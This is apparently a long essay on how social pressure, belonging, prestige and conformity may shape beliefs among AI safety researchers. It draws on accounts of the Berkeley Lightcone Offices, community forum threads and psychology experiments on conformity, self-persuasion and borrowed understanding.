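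Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture whom people read or learn from. It is also weak evidence of why people hold their beliefs. Historians and chemists seldom write papers together because they study different things, not because they are afraid to. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, so it misses much of the work that the Berkeley groups discuss most. Still, it suggests that a safety researcher is unlikely to have a co-author who would question her whole account of the problem, and co-authors are among the few people who will read a draft closely enough to do so.

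Transformer's reporting on the field's insularity shows that the same people can be present in many parts of a researcher's life. Applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years, and a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds MATS and much of the field's other training. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

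The same article repeats reasons that researchers outside universities gave the AI professor David Krueger for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. A researcher in that position who gave up an agenda might lose her readers as well as her friends. But this overlap also makes it hard to tell belonging from career pressure, since the friends who might disapprove can be the ones who recommend her for the next grant. The Transformer article shows that the pressure could exist and quotes people who believe it does, but interviews about institutions can't show how many researchers changed their minds because of it.

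### The Lightcone Offices

The best-documented hub is the Berkeley office that Lightcone, the team behind LessWrong, opened in August 2021 for people working on catastrophic risks, effective altruism and rationalist projects, and closed in March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace published their messages explaining the decision to the people who worked there. They estimate that 500 to 600 people used the office, counting guests and people who came to parties. Rent was $70,000 a month, about one and a half times what Lightcone needed to pay, and food and drink cost another $35,000. With contractors and staff time, the office cost about $1.4 million a year.

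The office closed mainly because Habryka had lost trust in the whole network of organisations it served, especially after FTX collapsed, and no longer felt sure that helping the network grow was good for the world. But his list of worries from October 2022 also covered social pressure. Many alignment researchers had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in the social environment there, and that they thought better after leaving Berkeley or keeping some distance from the core of the community. Several people he had considered promising a few years earlier now felt an active urge to stay away.

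He had doubts about this evidence and said he didn't know whether the people who left really did better work. He also suspected that he might be feeling alienated because his surroundings had become more professional, and that people in that mood tend to invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old days. (He separately disliked the influence of machine learning's own status hierarchy.) Other possible explanations are that people who leave a busy shared office get fewer interruptions, and that people who leave any city like to think they were right to go.

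When a reader asked what the mechanism might be, someone replied in the comments that the Bay Area had a strong, high-stakes but ambiguous status hierarchy. In this account, people felt they had to adopt certain views and show "good judgement" to get anything done, especially once money became scarce after FTX collapsed. If that is right, people who left Berkeley were escaping rank and career pressure at least as much as the wish to belong.

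The inner circle is better evidence for the belonging view. Habryka wrote that such circles had become much worse as money and status arrived and as Lightcone and Constellation opened, and that he had felt stressed about being left out of some important group or event. He ran the organisation that decided who got a key to the office, so his stress suggests that high rank doesn't end the worry about exclusion. That fits badly with the idea that people want only higher rank.

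He also felt strong pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward. He gave in, and later thought it was probably a terrible mistake. People who don't pick up social cues easily may also be the ones who ask in front of everyone what a fashionable term means. If the hosts screen for social ease, the office could lose some of those questions, even if nobody is screened for their opinions.

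Pace said that he and his colleagues invited people whose work they respected and people in good standing in the wider community, meaning that others read their research, or that they had major funding or an important organisation. They left out people who had broken serious norms or whom many others would find off-putting. In the final year good standing dominated his choices, and more and more of those who qualified were people he didn't think had done great work. An invitation therefore mainly showed that others had already accepted the person.

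Other parts of Pace's report don't fit the picture of a close group whose members change their opinions to stay in it. He complained that people hadn't invested much in each other. Few new projects came out of the office except among people who had long known each other, and the place didn't seem to inspire much devotion. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice nerds. One person who worked there often couldn't tell whether newcomers were asking about research out of curiosity or to find out what was rewarded, because the questions sounded the same. If Pace was right, a fair amount of the agreement in the office came from ambition, and little of it came from affection.

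A proposal in the comments shows how choosing who works in an office could shape how everyone there thinks about the research. Someone who had worked in the office since shortly after it opened advised the founder of a possible new one to make sure at least 60 to 70% of the people there wanted to understand agents, and to prefer them to people who wanted to reduce risk from AI. The commenter associated that interest with curiosity. But it is also close to the defining interest of one agenda, agent foundations, and another reader objected strongly to locking in a particular way of doing the research. A newcomer to such an office would learn within a week which kinds of questions people there found interesting, and nobody would have to press her to agree.

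### How people talk at hubs and events

Most of the pressure that people describe comes from small habits of conversation, and nearly all of these habits have a respectable use.

Jargon saves time between people who know what it means. Hyvärinen noticed that enthusiasts often explained a term quite differently from how she had understood it, and when she asked for details, they might discover that they weren't sure what it meant either. Until she asked, both people had felt that they agreed because they used the same word. The enthusiasts also liked to answer questions with links. If she had already read the page, they tended to give up and say it was fine to have different views, which was friendly but left her without an answer. She wondered whether some were afraid of saying something wrong and putting her off the cause.

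LessWrong users once wrote "phyg" instead of "cult", moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that search engines wouldn't connect the forum with cults. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022) thought that a secret in-group word for "cult" was much more cult-like than a few search results. Another defended the habit as a way to discuss a touchy subject without attracting people who were looking for dirt. Both have a point, but the word's main effect on newcomers who had to ask what it meant would have been to make them aware that they were new.

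At events in the field, people sometimes ask each other early in a conversation for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. A number is clearer than "quite worried", but a stranger also learns from it which crowd the speaker belongs to, and the order in which people answer can affect the numbers they give. Suppose five people at a retreat answer in turn, one of whom privately thinks 80% while the other four think 20%. Each person after the first reports a figure halfway between their own view and the average of what they have heard. If the worried person speaks last, the five reports average 26%. If that person speaks first, they average about 50%. It is sensible for each speaker to treat the others' answers as evidence, but the later speakers count the first number several times, because it has already raised the figures in between.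 If all five wrote their numbers down before anyone spoke, the average would be 32%.

Sempere recalls meeting someone at an effective altruism social event who put the chance of AI doom by 2070 at 96%, despite having done badly on a tool that tests whether people's probabilities are realistic. Sempere's own estimate was around 10%. He also describes a subtler pressure in his circle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities, and Nate Soares had argued that this method makes the answer too low. Sempere wanted to give Soares's argument some weight, but felt that the people around him expected him to treat the matter as closed because Soares had dealt with it in a blog post.

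A newcomer can also learn her place from whether anyone wants to hear her opinion. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, written by a student who was leaving Stanford to work on alignment, objects to people talking about each other as researchers of a certain percentile who should do something else if that percentile is too low. One commenter had attended a 2015 workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that taught reasoning skills. A senior person there said the commenter, who had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months, was probably not smart enough for alignment. Others were more encouraging, so the commenter stayed. Two years later the senior person admitted to having been wrong.

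Several readers defended filtering, saying that medicine and the army do it and that bad alignment work can do harm. Someone who had tried alignment and given it up wished people had been blunter at the start. These are reasonable points about who should do the research, but the remark at the workshop may also have affected what the people who stay think about. The same commenter said that newcomers start asking whether somebody of high status believes they can do the work, when they should be finding out whether they can.

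Somebody who is angry with a group can evidently still hold on to its framing. In the thread, the student attacked the community's manners but took for granted its forecast that the world was about to end. A reader asked whether a culture could be broken in just the right way to get that one conclusion right, and whether the student had worked it out independently. The student replied that this was "you're in a cult" stuff and refused to discuss it. The question may well have been rude, but it was fair. Another commenter pointed to surveys in which machine learning researchers gave a small but real chance of extinction, and a third answered that some of those researchers might have got the idea from the same community.

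Prominent people and companies are often judged more charitably than others. Habryka reported that several influential people had privately asked him to delete or threaten action against posts and comments on LessWrong, including some that said OpenAI didn't take alignment very seriously. None of them had first posted a reply defending their position. He thought people would have discussed most of these subjects openly on the forum seven years earlier. The requests seem to have had more to do with reputation than with friendship, but a newcomer who saw a critical post disappear would have concluded in either case that such criticism was unwelcome.

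Retreats and camps intensify all of this, because people eat, sleep and argue in the same place for days. Sempere took part in ESPR, a rationality camp for teenagers that CFAR organised until 2019, and says he is a bit freaked out by how far it cut people off from the normal flow of their lives. He quotes a CFAR co-founder, who had left the organisation by then, as saying the workshops were meant, usually covertly, to make people scared about AI risk in a particular way and perhaps recruit them to projects like MIRI's. The co-founder also said the organisers arranged the sessions so participants would be less inclined to notice this and object.

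If that is accurate, it was closer to manipulation than to ordinary friendliness. The account is one former insider's view of events several years in the past, and the co-founder had plainly lost sympathy with the organisation. An ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to reduce these problems. Sempere warns that he was reacting to ideas he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, that perhaps nobody holds them any more, and that putting a feeling into words can turn into inventing reasons for it.

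### What people get from being in the room

Defenders of hubs say that much of research can't be learned from papers. One researcher who used the Lightcone Offices during a MATS summer thought that being able to talk to so many alignment researchers had made learning more than three times as fast. That figure is a personal impression, and it compares the office with having no colleagues at all. It's still easy to believe, because a beginner can lose a week to a mistake that a colleague nearby would spot in a minute.

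Familiarity saves time in other ways too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on people he already knew, because he had to vet everyone else. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. These are good reasons to work closely with people one trusts, but weaker reasons to talk only to them, because a researcher can get a quick opinion from a friend and still send the draft to a stranger.

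Defenders also say that people disagree more frankly with colleagues they know. The comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* contain a good example. Habryka had claimed that many people who said they did alignment research were mainly trying to make the subject look respectable, and he put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category. Rohin Shah, who worked there, called this "pretty wild" and said the true share of his teams' effort was about 10%, or 20% during one project. Habryka answered that he had got the idea from conversations with Shah. They eventually worked out that Habryka had probably misunderstood him. Shah had said that most of the people he worked with were trying to convince others that the problem was real, meaning his collaborators on that one project, and Habryka had thought he meant the whole safety team.

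Habryka and Shah both wrote frankly, and neither seems to have lost anything by it. But the misunderstanding had come from a private conversation, and they cleared it up in public and in writing, where Shah could see how Habryka had understood him. Someone who had only heard Habryka's version in the office kitchen would have gone on believing it, and might have repeated it as common knowledge among people familiar with DeepMind.

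Both men, like Turner in 2023, also risked less by disagreeing than a newcomer would. If belonging matters more than rank, people should disagree more openly once they feel secure in the group, even if they have gained no rank. A programme could look for this by comparing fellows who have been promised a further six months with equally able fellows still waiting to hear, although the first group would also be sure of six months' pay.

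Pace still wanted people to meet in person after the office closed. Before it shut, he had interviewed the leaders of three organisations based there and 13 other users, and he came away more hopeful because he learned of benefits he hadn't known about. He thought the mistake had been to commit for a long time to a fixed set of people, and said he would prefer something like an ongoing festival, with workshops and retreats for different audiences. Lightcone went on to run Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. When a reader asked in the comments how Lighthaven differed from the office, Pace said it was close to the festival he had described, and that the team had never decided that meeting in person was unimportant. People who come for a weekend have less to lose by disagreeing than people who keep a desk there, but they have less time to learn how an experienced researcher works.

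## Does outward agreement turn into belief?

On her online course, Hyvärinen talked like someone who worried about AI, but she remained unconvinced. If most newcomers are like her, social pressure fills the field with people who say more than they believe. That would be bad for honest discussion, but the charge of unearned conviction holds only if someone comes to believe what the group says. That person could be the speaker, who gradually persuades herself, as Pope implied when he said that the pressure affects private thought. It could also be a listener who takes the speaker's agreement as sincere.

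### Clear lines and a moving light

In the best-known experiments on conformity, which Solomon Asch published in 1951, participants said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who judged alone hardly ever got it wrong. But each participant answered after several others, who were secretly working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports that 32% of participants' answers on those trials were wrong, and that 74% of participants gave at least one wrong answer. When Asch interviewed people afterwards, some who had gone along said they had begun to distrust their own eyes. Others had known the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out.

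In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, who drew the distinction between normative and informational influence, repeated the experiment with some participants behind partitions. These participants answered by pressing buttons and believed their answers were anonymous. They made slightly fewer errors than participants who answered face to face, about six on average against about seven, so some of the open agreement was insincere. But even with no approval to gain, they followed the group fairly often, presumably because they took its answers as evidence. Participants who wrote down their own answer before hearing anyone else's made far fewer errors.

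In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif had asked people a harder question, which was how far a point of light moved in a completely dark room. The light is fixed, but small movements of the eye make it appear to wander. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) recount in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* that when people judged the distance together, their estimates quickly converged on a common figure, which differed from group to group, and they kept to it when they later judged alone. Groups often kept their figure even after newcomers had replaced the people who first settled on it. In a later version with sounds, some people settled on a figure with a member of a group they already belonged to, and others with a stranger. Those in the first set held to their figure more firmly, and were much more likely to win the others over than to be won over by them.

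People can often keep their own opinion when they can see the answer for themselves, and are more inclined to adopt the group's when they can't. Mira can check whether her probe detected a particular lie, much as Asch's subjects could compare the lines. She can't yet check whether probes will matter against systems that don't exist, so that question is more like judging how far the light moved, except that she has arguments to consider as well as other people's estimates.

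### Silence that looks like understanding

Miller and McFarland (2024) describe a familiar scene in *When Social Comparison Goes Awry*, a chapter first published in 1991. A professor pauses during a difficult lecture and asks for questions. Nearly all the students are lost, but they see calm faces and no raised hands, and keep quiet. Each concludes that the others are following.

The two psychologists had staged a version of this in 1987. Students read a deliberately unintelligible article, and the experimenter told them they could ask for help if they had serious trouble with it. Nobody did, yet the students guessed that others had understood the article better than they had. Each student knew that embarrassment had stopped her from asking, but assumed that others were less easily embarrassed and would have asked if they needed to. When the instructions ruled out questions from the start,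 this difference in guesses disappeared, because silence was no longer a sign of understanding.

Willer and colleagues cite a similar finding from outside the laboratory. In a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller, most college students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were.

None of this makes a student believe the article. She knows that she hasn't understood it. But suppose Mira is in a reading group of eight that has just worked through a confusing argument about deceptive AI, and nobody asks a question. It looks to her as if the other seven all think the argument makes sense, so she naturally concludes that it is sound and she is slow. She might then sensibly defer to them and accept its conclusion. The other seven might each do the same, and the group would then sincerely believe something that none of its members had understood.

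In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everyone praises the emperor's invisible clothes until a child laughs, and then the pretence collapses. Willer and colleagues wanted to know why such pretences don't always collapse when someone questions them.

### Grading the dissenter

They suspected that people who have gone along with a group worry about looking insincere, and criticise anyone who disagrees in order to prove that they meant it.

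To test this, the researchers invited 52 students to taste three non-alcoholic wines. All three came from one bottle, but they had added vinegar to the third. Each participant saw ratings on a computer from four other tasters, who were actually simulated. These four gave the first wine As and Bs and the identical second wine Cs and Ds, so the second averaged worse than the wine with vinegar. After the participant rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster gave both identical wines an A. Finally, half the participants graded the other tasters' ability publicly, and half did so anonymously.

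Of the 51 participants whose data survived a computer crash, 27 followed the majority and rated the second wine below the first. In public, these 27 graded the lone dissenter below the tasters who had agreed with the majority, but in private they graded the dissenter higher. Participants who had not followed the majority preferred the dissenter in both conditions.

Some of the 27 participants probably did prefer the first wine. Another 11 rated the second wine higher, against the majority, so people's impressions of the same drink can vary. But people who sincerely preferred the first wine would have had no reason to grade the dissenter differently in public and in private.

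The next experiment is closer to reading alignment research. Seventy-six students read part of an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as nonsense to test whether an academic journal would print it. Willer and colleagues attributed it to an invented Harvard philosopher with a "genius grant". Students graded the essay from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The average was 1.56 among those who graded it privately and 2.73 among those who graded it in public after four simulated readers had praised it. The students who had praised the essay then gave the one critic a lower grade, again only when the others would see their grades.

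In private, though, these students rated the critic and the people who had praised the essay about equally. With the wine, participants had privately sided with the dissenter. Perhaps the students were less sure that the critic was right, because the essay was difficult and supposedly by a Harvard professor. If so, their praise was partly pretence and partly an honest guess.

A third experiment tested whether the tactic works. Forty-five students read the same essay and heard about somebody who had praised it in a group. In one version, this person had rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. In the other, both got 5. The students then guessed what the person had privately thought of the essay. Their guesses averaged 7.73 out of 10 for the person who had rated the critic lower and 6.31 for the person who had rated both the same. Students who disliked the essay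 themselves were no more suspicious than the rest.

Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that this argument implies a norm will have enforcers as long as the group has insecure members. But enforcing the norm may not always be such a good disguise. The person in the third experiment graded the critic because everybody had to grade everybody, whereas someone who goes out of her way to attack a critic over lunch might just look defensive.

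Willer and colleagues didn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. They thought it unlikely that beliefs had changed much in their experiments, but couldn't rule out larger changes in ordinary life. People conformed only when they had some doubt about their own judgement. In a pilot with 18 people, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, but this had no measurable effect because participants were sure that it tasted worse.

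Fellows on an interpretability programme have plenty of doubts. If a visitor says that probes seem irrelevant, the fellow who objects most sharply may have been wondering the same thing. Others at the table would probably take her for the firmest believer. The students in these experiments were strangers at computer terminals who had little reason to expect to meet again, and Willer and colleagues thought the effect might be stronger in groups whose approval people depend on. It might also be weaker among good friends like Hyvärinen's, who may not need proof of each other's sincerity.

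### What a nod is worth

A listener who takes assent as a sign of belief is wrong more often when fewer doubters speak up. In a hypothetical workshop of 100 people, 50 are convinced of an agenda and always assent when somebody states it. If 80% of the doubters speak up, the other 10 assent, so someone who assents is 83% likely to be convinced. If only 20% speak up, 40 doubters assent and the figure falls to 56%, barely above the 50% a listener could have assumed before hearing anyone.

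A newcomer who is used to frank discussion will overestimate agreement at a workshop where most doubters keep quiet. Suppose that of 20 people at the workshop, ten are convinced, eight have doubts but nod along, and two object. She assumes that four in five doubters speak up, as they do in the discussions she is used to, so she takes two objections to mean two or three doubters and concludes that 17 or 18 people are convinced. If someone who privately agrees with the objectors replies to them sharply, she will think that person is convinced too, and next time there may be only one objection.

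This is probably the easiest way for outward agreement to become belief, because it doesn't require self-deception. The newcomer gives other people's opinions reasonable weight but becomes overconfident because she has miscounted them.

She can't work out the rate from the mood of the room, which may be friendly in both cases. *Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2020) models a society in which people who voice an unpopular opinion are thought to have bad values. The model can have several stable outcomes, some with much more conformity than others. Two workshops with the same mix of opinions might therefore differ in how many doubters speak, perhaps because of what happened to the first person who did. The prevailing norm in the model can also affect private beliefs, through persuasion and through people's wish to believe what suits them. Organisers could measure a workshop's rate by collecting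 anonymous written answers before the discussion and comparing them with what people then say.

### Speakers who persuade themselves

The speaker's beliefs may also change. People describe a new colleague more favourably to somebody who likes him, and they later remember his behaviour more favourably too (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021). Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect.

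In a 1978 experiment by Higgins and William Rholes, participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be seen favourably or unfavourably. For example, someone who never changes his mind might be persistent or stubborn. They then described the man to a listener who had to identify him, and who they had learned either liked or disliked him. Participants slanted their descriptions to match the listener's opinion. When they later tried to recall the original essay, their memories had the same slant, even if they first tried two weeks afterwards. Participants who knew the listener's opinion and expected to write a description, but never wrote one, showed no such bias.

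In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, Echterhoff and colleagues tested whether it matters who is listening. They had 66 students at the University of Cologne describe a man called Michael, either to a fellow student or to a trainee from a nearby hairdressing school, a group the students felt was less like them. Coders scored the descriptions and the later memories from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive) without knowing which listener each student had.

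| Listener | Listener's attitude to Michael | Average description | Average memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow student | Liked him | +1.59 | +0.91 |
| Fellow student | Disliked him | −1.62 | −0.82 |
| Hairdressing trainee | Liked him | +1.59 | +0.75 |
| Hairdressing trainee | Disliked him | −0.65 | +0.29 |

The students told both kinds of listener roughly what the listener wanted to hear about Michael. After talking to a fellow student, they also remembered him that way. After talking to a trainee, the difference in their memories was small enough to be due to chance. The students trusted a fellow student's judgement of people more than a trainee's, and this trust seemed to explain at least part of the result.

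Another experiment by the same researchers, with 65 students, suggests that the speaker must also feel that the listener has accepted the description. Ten minutes after writing, half the participants heard that the listener had recognised Michael from their description, and their memories showed the usual bias. The other half heard that the listener had failed to recognise him. Their descriptions had been just as slanted, but their memories showed no bias.

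These results may explain why Hyvärinen could speak in her "AI safety compatible" mode without coming to believe what she said. She knew she was performing. But someone who says the same words to people she feels at one with, and sees them nod, is in the same position as the speakers whose memories shifted. So whether speakers come to believe what they say depends on how far they trust the people they are talking to.

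A later article also called *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* compared audiences of different rank. Students described an employee either to another student with a temporary job at the company or to a member of its board. They adjusted their descriptions for both, but their memories of the employee shifted to match only after writing for the other student, whom they trusted more. This fits the view that belonging matters more than rank. Mira might say something agreeable to a famous researcher at dinner without coming to believe it, but she might come to believe what she tells the other fellows every day.

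But a board member isn't a mentor, and nobody in that study had a reason to admire him as a judge of people. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found that German speakers' memories did shift towards the opinion of a Turkish audience when it had relevant expertise or consisted of three people who all agreed. A fellow's mentor usually has expertise, and the people a fellow eats lunch with often agree with each other.

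The effect has held up fairly well. For example, *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) found it again in 70 Chinese students, both when they typed messages and when they talked face to face. But the shifts are small. The Cologne students whose listener liked Michael differed by less than two points out of a possible ten from those whose listener didn't. Nearly all of this research is also about impressions of one stranger, formed from a few ambiguous sentences by people who had no earlier opinion of him. A newcomer in her first weeks, who has no settled opinion about an agenda, is in a similar position, unlike a researcher with years of her own results.

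### Arguing for what one opposes

Older research studied people who did have an opinion and argued against it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions contradict their attitudes. They can blame whoever told them to act if they had no choice, but if they acted freely, they tend to relieve the discomfort by changing their attitude. For decades psychologists tested this by asking students to write in favour of something most students dislike, such as higher fees. In a well-known 1983 study, Croyle and Cooper reported a very large effect with ten students in each group.

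In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment with improvements in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main comparison. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic. One group wrote arguments for the rise after an experimenter had stressed that doing so was completely up to them. A second group was simply told to write them. A third group, also told it had a choice, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

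The choice made no difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant full support for the rise, students who had written by choice averaged 2.60 and those told to write averaged 2.66. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) report in their reply to critics, *When Replication Fails*, that students who had argued for the rise were nevertheless somewhat less opposed to it than students who had written about something else.

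Critics objected that even students in the "no choice" group felt moderately free to refuse. They rated their freedom at 4.44 out of 9 on average, against 6.50 in the free group, so perhaps both groups felt the discomfort and changed their minds. Sleegers and colleagues answered that nine earlier studies had supported the theory even though their "no choice" groups felt freer than this one. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments, none of which averaged more than 70 people per group.

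For AI safety, the more useful result is the small shift that did appear. It can be explained without discomfort, since a student who has to produce three arguments for higher fees may simply notice that such arguments exist. Five minutes of arguing for the rise converted very few of the writers, and their average of about 2.6 means that most still firmly opposed it.

Mira's situation differs in two ways that could make the effect larger. Over twelve weeks she explains why interpretability matters to friends, to visitors and in her final talk, and she wasn't opposed to it at the start. If people change their views by thinking of arguments, her confidence should also depend on which arguments she practises. A programme that asks every fellow to argue for their project, and nobody to argue against it, would give them practice on only one side.

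### Understanding that belongs to somebody else

A newcomer can also be wrong about how much she herself understands. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about made-up natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a light source. Some participants read that scientists fully understood the phenomenon and others that scientists couldn't yet explain it, but nobody read an explanation. In all four experiments, participants rated their own understanding higher if they had read that scientists understood the phenomenon. This didn't happen when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so participants seem to have been counting knowledge they could have looked up as their own.

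Rabb, Han and Sloman (2021), in *How Others Drive Our Sense of Understanding of Policies*, found the same thing with public policy, testing 1,767 people across five experiments. Telling participants that others understood a policy raised their sense of understanding it themselves, whatever their politics. Their attitudes towards the policies were related to this sense of understanding but not to their actual knowledge. Those who overestimated their knowledge the most tended to hold more extreme positions.

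These experiments come closest to demonstrating unearned conviction. A newcomer to a hub full of researchers who understand circuits may feel that she understands circuits too, because she could always ask one of them. This could happen even if she feared no one and wanted no one's approval.

Miller and McFarland's students felt behind when they thought that others understood, while Sloman and Rabb's participants felt better informed. This is probably because the students had just tried to read the article and failed, whereas Sloman and Rabb's participants hadn't tried to use their supposed knowledge. If so, people who feel they understand something because others do should keep feeling that way until they have to use the knowledge. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, after trying to explain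 how they work. That is a good reason to ask Mira to state her argument without jargon early in the programme, and in private, where she can fail without embarrassment.

Difficult writing by admired people can produce a similar illusion. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that readers often judge an obscure text to be profound because they have failed to understand it. A reader who trusts an author assumes that a difficult passage is worth the effort. If she works at it and still can't find the meaning, she may conclude that it is even deeper than she thought. Her admiration then gives the next reader another reason to trust the author. Admirers may also discuss the text and offer interpretations, and the author gets the credit for the best of them.

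Sperber mainly offered an explanation, and some hard texts are deep. But in a 2004 study, Willer found that people rated Sokal's nonsense as better and more intelligible when they thought a famous Harvard professor had written it. So the name also affected how well they thought they had understood it.

Turner skipped what confused him, but Sperber's reader works at the difficult passage and still doesn't notice anything wrong. Either reader can check their understanding by writing down what the passage rules out. If every possible result would fit the passage, either the reader hasn't understood it yet or there isn't much to understand.

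### What researchers guess about each other

The closest evidence from AI safety comes from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. In early 2024 it surveyed about a hundred alignment researchers and a larger group of effective altruists. It asked respondents what they believed and what they thought their community believed, and their guesses about the community were wrong on several questions. For example, alignment researchers overestimated how much their colleagues opposed alignment work that might also make AI systems more capable.

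This looks like pluralistic ignorance, which would lead newcomers to learn a stricter rule than most of the field believes in. But researchers could also have guessed wrong because the strictest people write the most posts, even if nobody was hiding an opinion. The respondents were volunteers, and AE Studio is known for promoting neglected approaches, so people open to unusual work may have been more willing to answer. The surveys also don't show whether anyone changed their mind because of what they thought others believed.

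No published study seems to have tested any of the four routes on people who work in AI safety. Researchers haven't compared what fellows say about their mentor's agenda in a seminar with what they write anonymously the same day. They haven't checked whether fellows who explain an agenda to sympathetic listeners become more confident in it than fellows who explain it to sceptics. Nor has anyone shown whether newcomers feel they understand an agenda better after merely hearing that the people in the next office understand it. The guru effect would be the easiest to test. Researchers could show readers a difficult forum post under either a famous name or an unknown one, then ask them what the post claims.

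## Does the prestige of people and agendas track their merit?

Readers might admire a difficult post more if it has a famous name on it, and they could be right to. If the best-known researchers usually have the best judgement, and the best-regarded agendas usually do the most to reduce risk, a newcomer who follows prestige will choose roughly the right work. Some of her confidence would also be justified, because she would have good reason to trust the people she copied. So the harm in copying depends partly on how well prestige tracks merit on different questions.

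### Good researchers and good strategists

In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (March 2025), Nanda wrote that when he gives talks about interpretability, the audience asks whether the work will really help with alignment, or whether it matters at all unless every leading company takes alignment seriously. He is happy to answer, but finds that people take his answers far too seriously. They assume somebody who is good at research must also be good at strategy, which here means judging how AI will develop and what would make it go well.

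Nanda gives two main reasons for doubting this. First, interpretability researchers get a lot of feedback from experiments, and some people do well with feedback but badly without it. They may form a poor opinion about the long run and never correct it, because they never see evidence strong enough to change their minds. Second, strategy takes knowledge that research doesn't, such as some idea of whether governments will take over AI development, how much companies will pay to make a system safer, and whether one company will get far ahead of the rest. Nanda says that most researchers, himself included, were not selected for knowing such things.

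He still counts research skill as some evidence. He gives more weight to groundbreaking work, such as Olah's first studies of circuits, especially if someone has done it more than once, since a single success could be luck. But such work mostly shows that a person can pursue an ambitious goal well, not that they can tell which goals will matter.

Being excellent at research can be a real but weak sign of being good at strategy. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 10 are good strategists and 20 are excellent at research. If four of the good strategists are among those 20, an excellent researcher has a 20% chance of being a good strategist, compared with 7.5% for anyone else. It would make sense to ask the excellent researchers about strategy first, even though four out of five of them aren't good at it.

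One reader replied that for most people a leading researcher is the best authority available. Nanda answered that the warning should still affect how sure they are after listening to one. If everybody deserves less trust than people thought, people can keep listening to the same experts but should hold the resulting opinions less confidently. Lowering their confidence does more to reduce unearned conviction than choosing different experts.

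Another reader thought Nanda had misunderstood his audiences. The reader argued that good judgement about strategy is hard to measure but status is easy to see, and that people ask film stars about world politics without supposing that acting teaches it. On this account, many of those who queue after a talk want inside information or contact with somebody important. The reader admitted attending one of Nanda's sessions mainly because Nanda had come top of his class in mathematics at Cambridge. Both explanations could be true of different people in the same queue, but Nanda's argument applies only to those who leave with a new opinion.

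Nanda's warning against trusting him may not persuade junior researchers, because it makes him look humble and sensible, which is another reason to trust him. A third reader compared him to the hero of *Life of Brian*, whose followers take his denial that he is the Messiah as further proof that he is. The reader expected some junior researchers to defer to Nanda even if he repeated the warning after every talk, and Nanda agreed. Trusting him more is an odd response to a request for less trust, but it isn't silly, since people who know the limits of their knowledge probably do have better judgement.

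When somebody asked how people should judge strategists instead, Nanda said he had no great answer. A policy researcher had suggested looking for influence over government policy, but Nanda considered that a very different skill. He looks for a record of predictions that weren't obvious, and gives extra credit to people like Shlegeris and Olah, whose views on subjects he knows well once struck him as wrong or ridiculous but later won him over. The second test seems a good one for Nanda, but a newcomer can't use it because she hasn't known any subject long enough to dismiss somebody's view and later find out it was right.

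### Whom people trusted about timelines

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said whom they deferred to most, second most and third most about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) reported their answers in *Deference on AI timelines*. The two most common answers were the respondent's own independent view and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the next most common answers, which were the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky.

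Clarke and McCaffary then grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together, because their views depended on similar assumptions and arguments. A respondent who named all three was relying largely on one line of argument. One commenter had expected respondents to give more weight to Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and to surveys of AI experts, but approved of the lower weight, partly because many of those experts had given inconsistent answers.

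The number of people who named themselves is hard to interpret. The same commenter suspected that people with independent views had been more eager to respond, because having one is "cool". Another pointed out that people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own, even in an anonymous survey. Someone else admitted that their own view was heavily influenced by hearing that Cotra said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo said five or seven years, although they would have given both forecasts less weight if they had judged the methods afresh.

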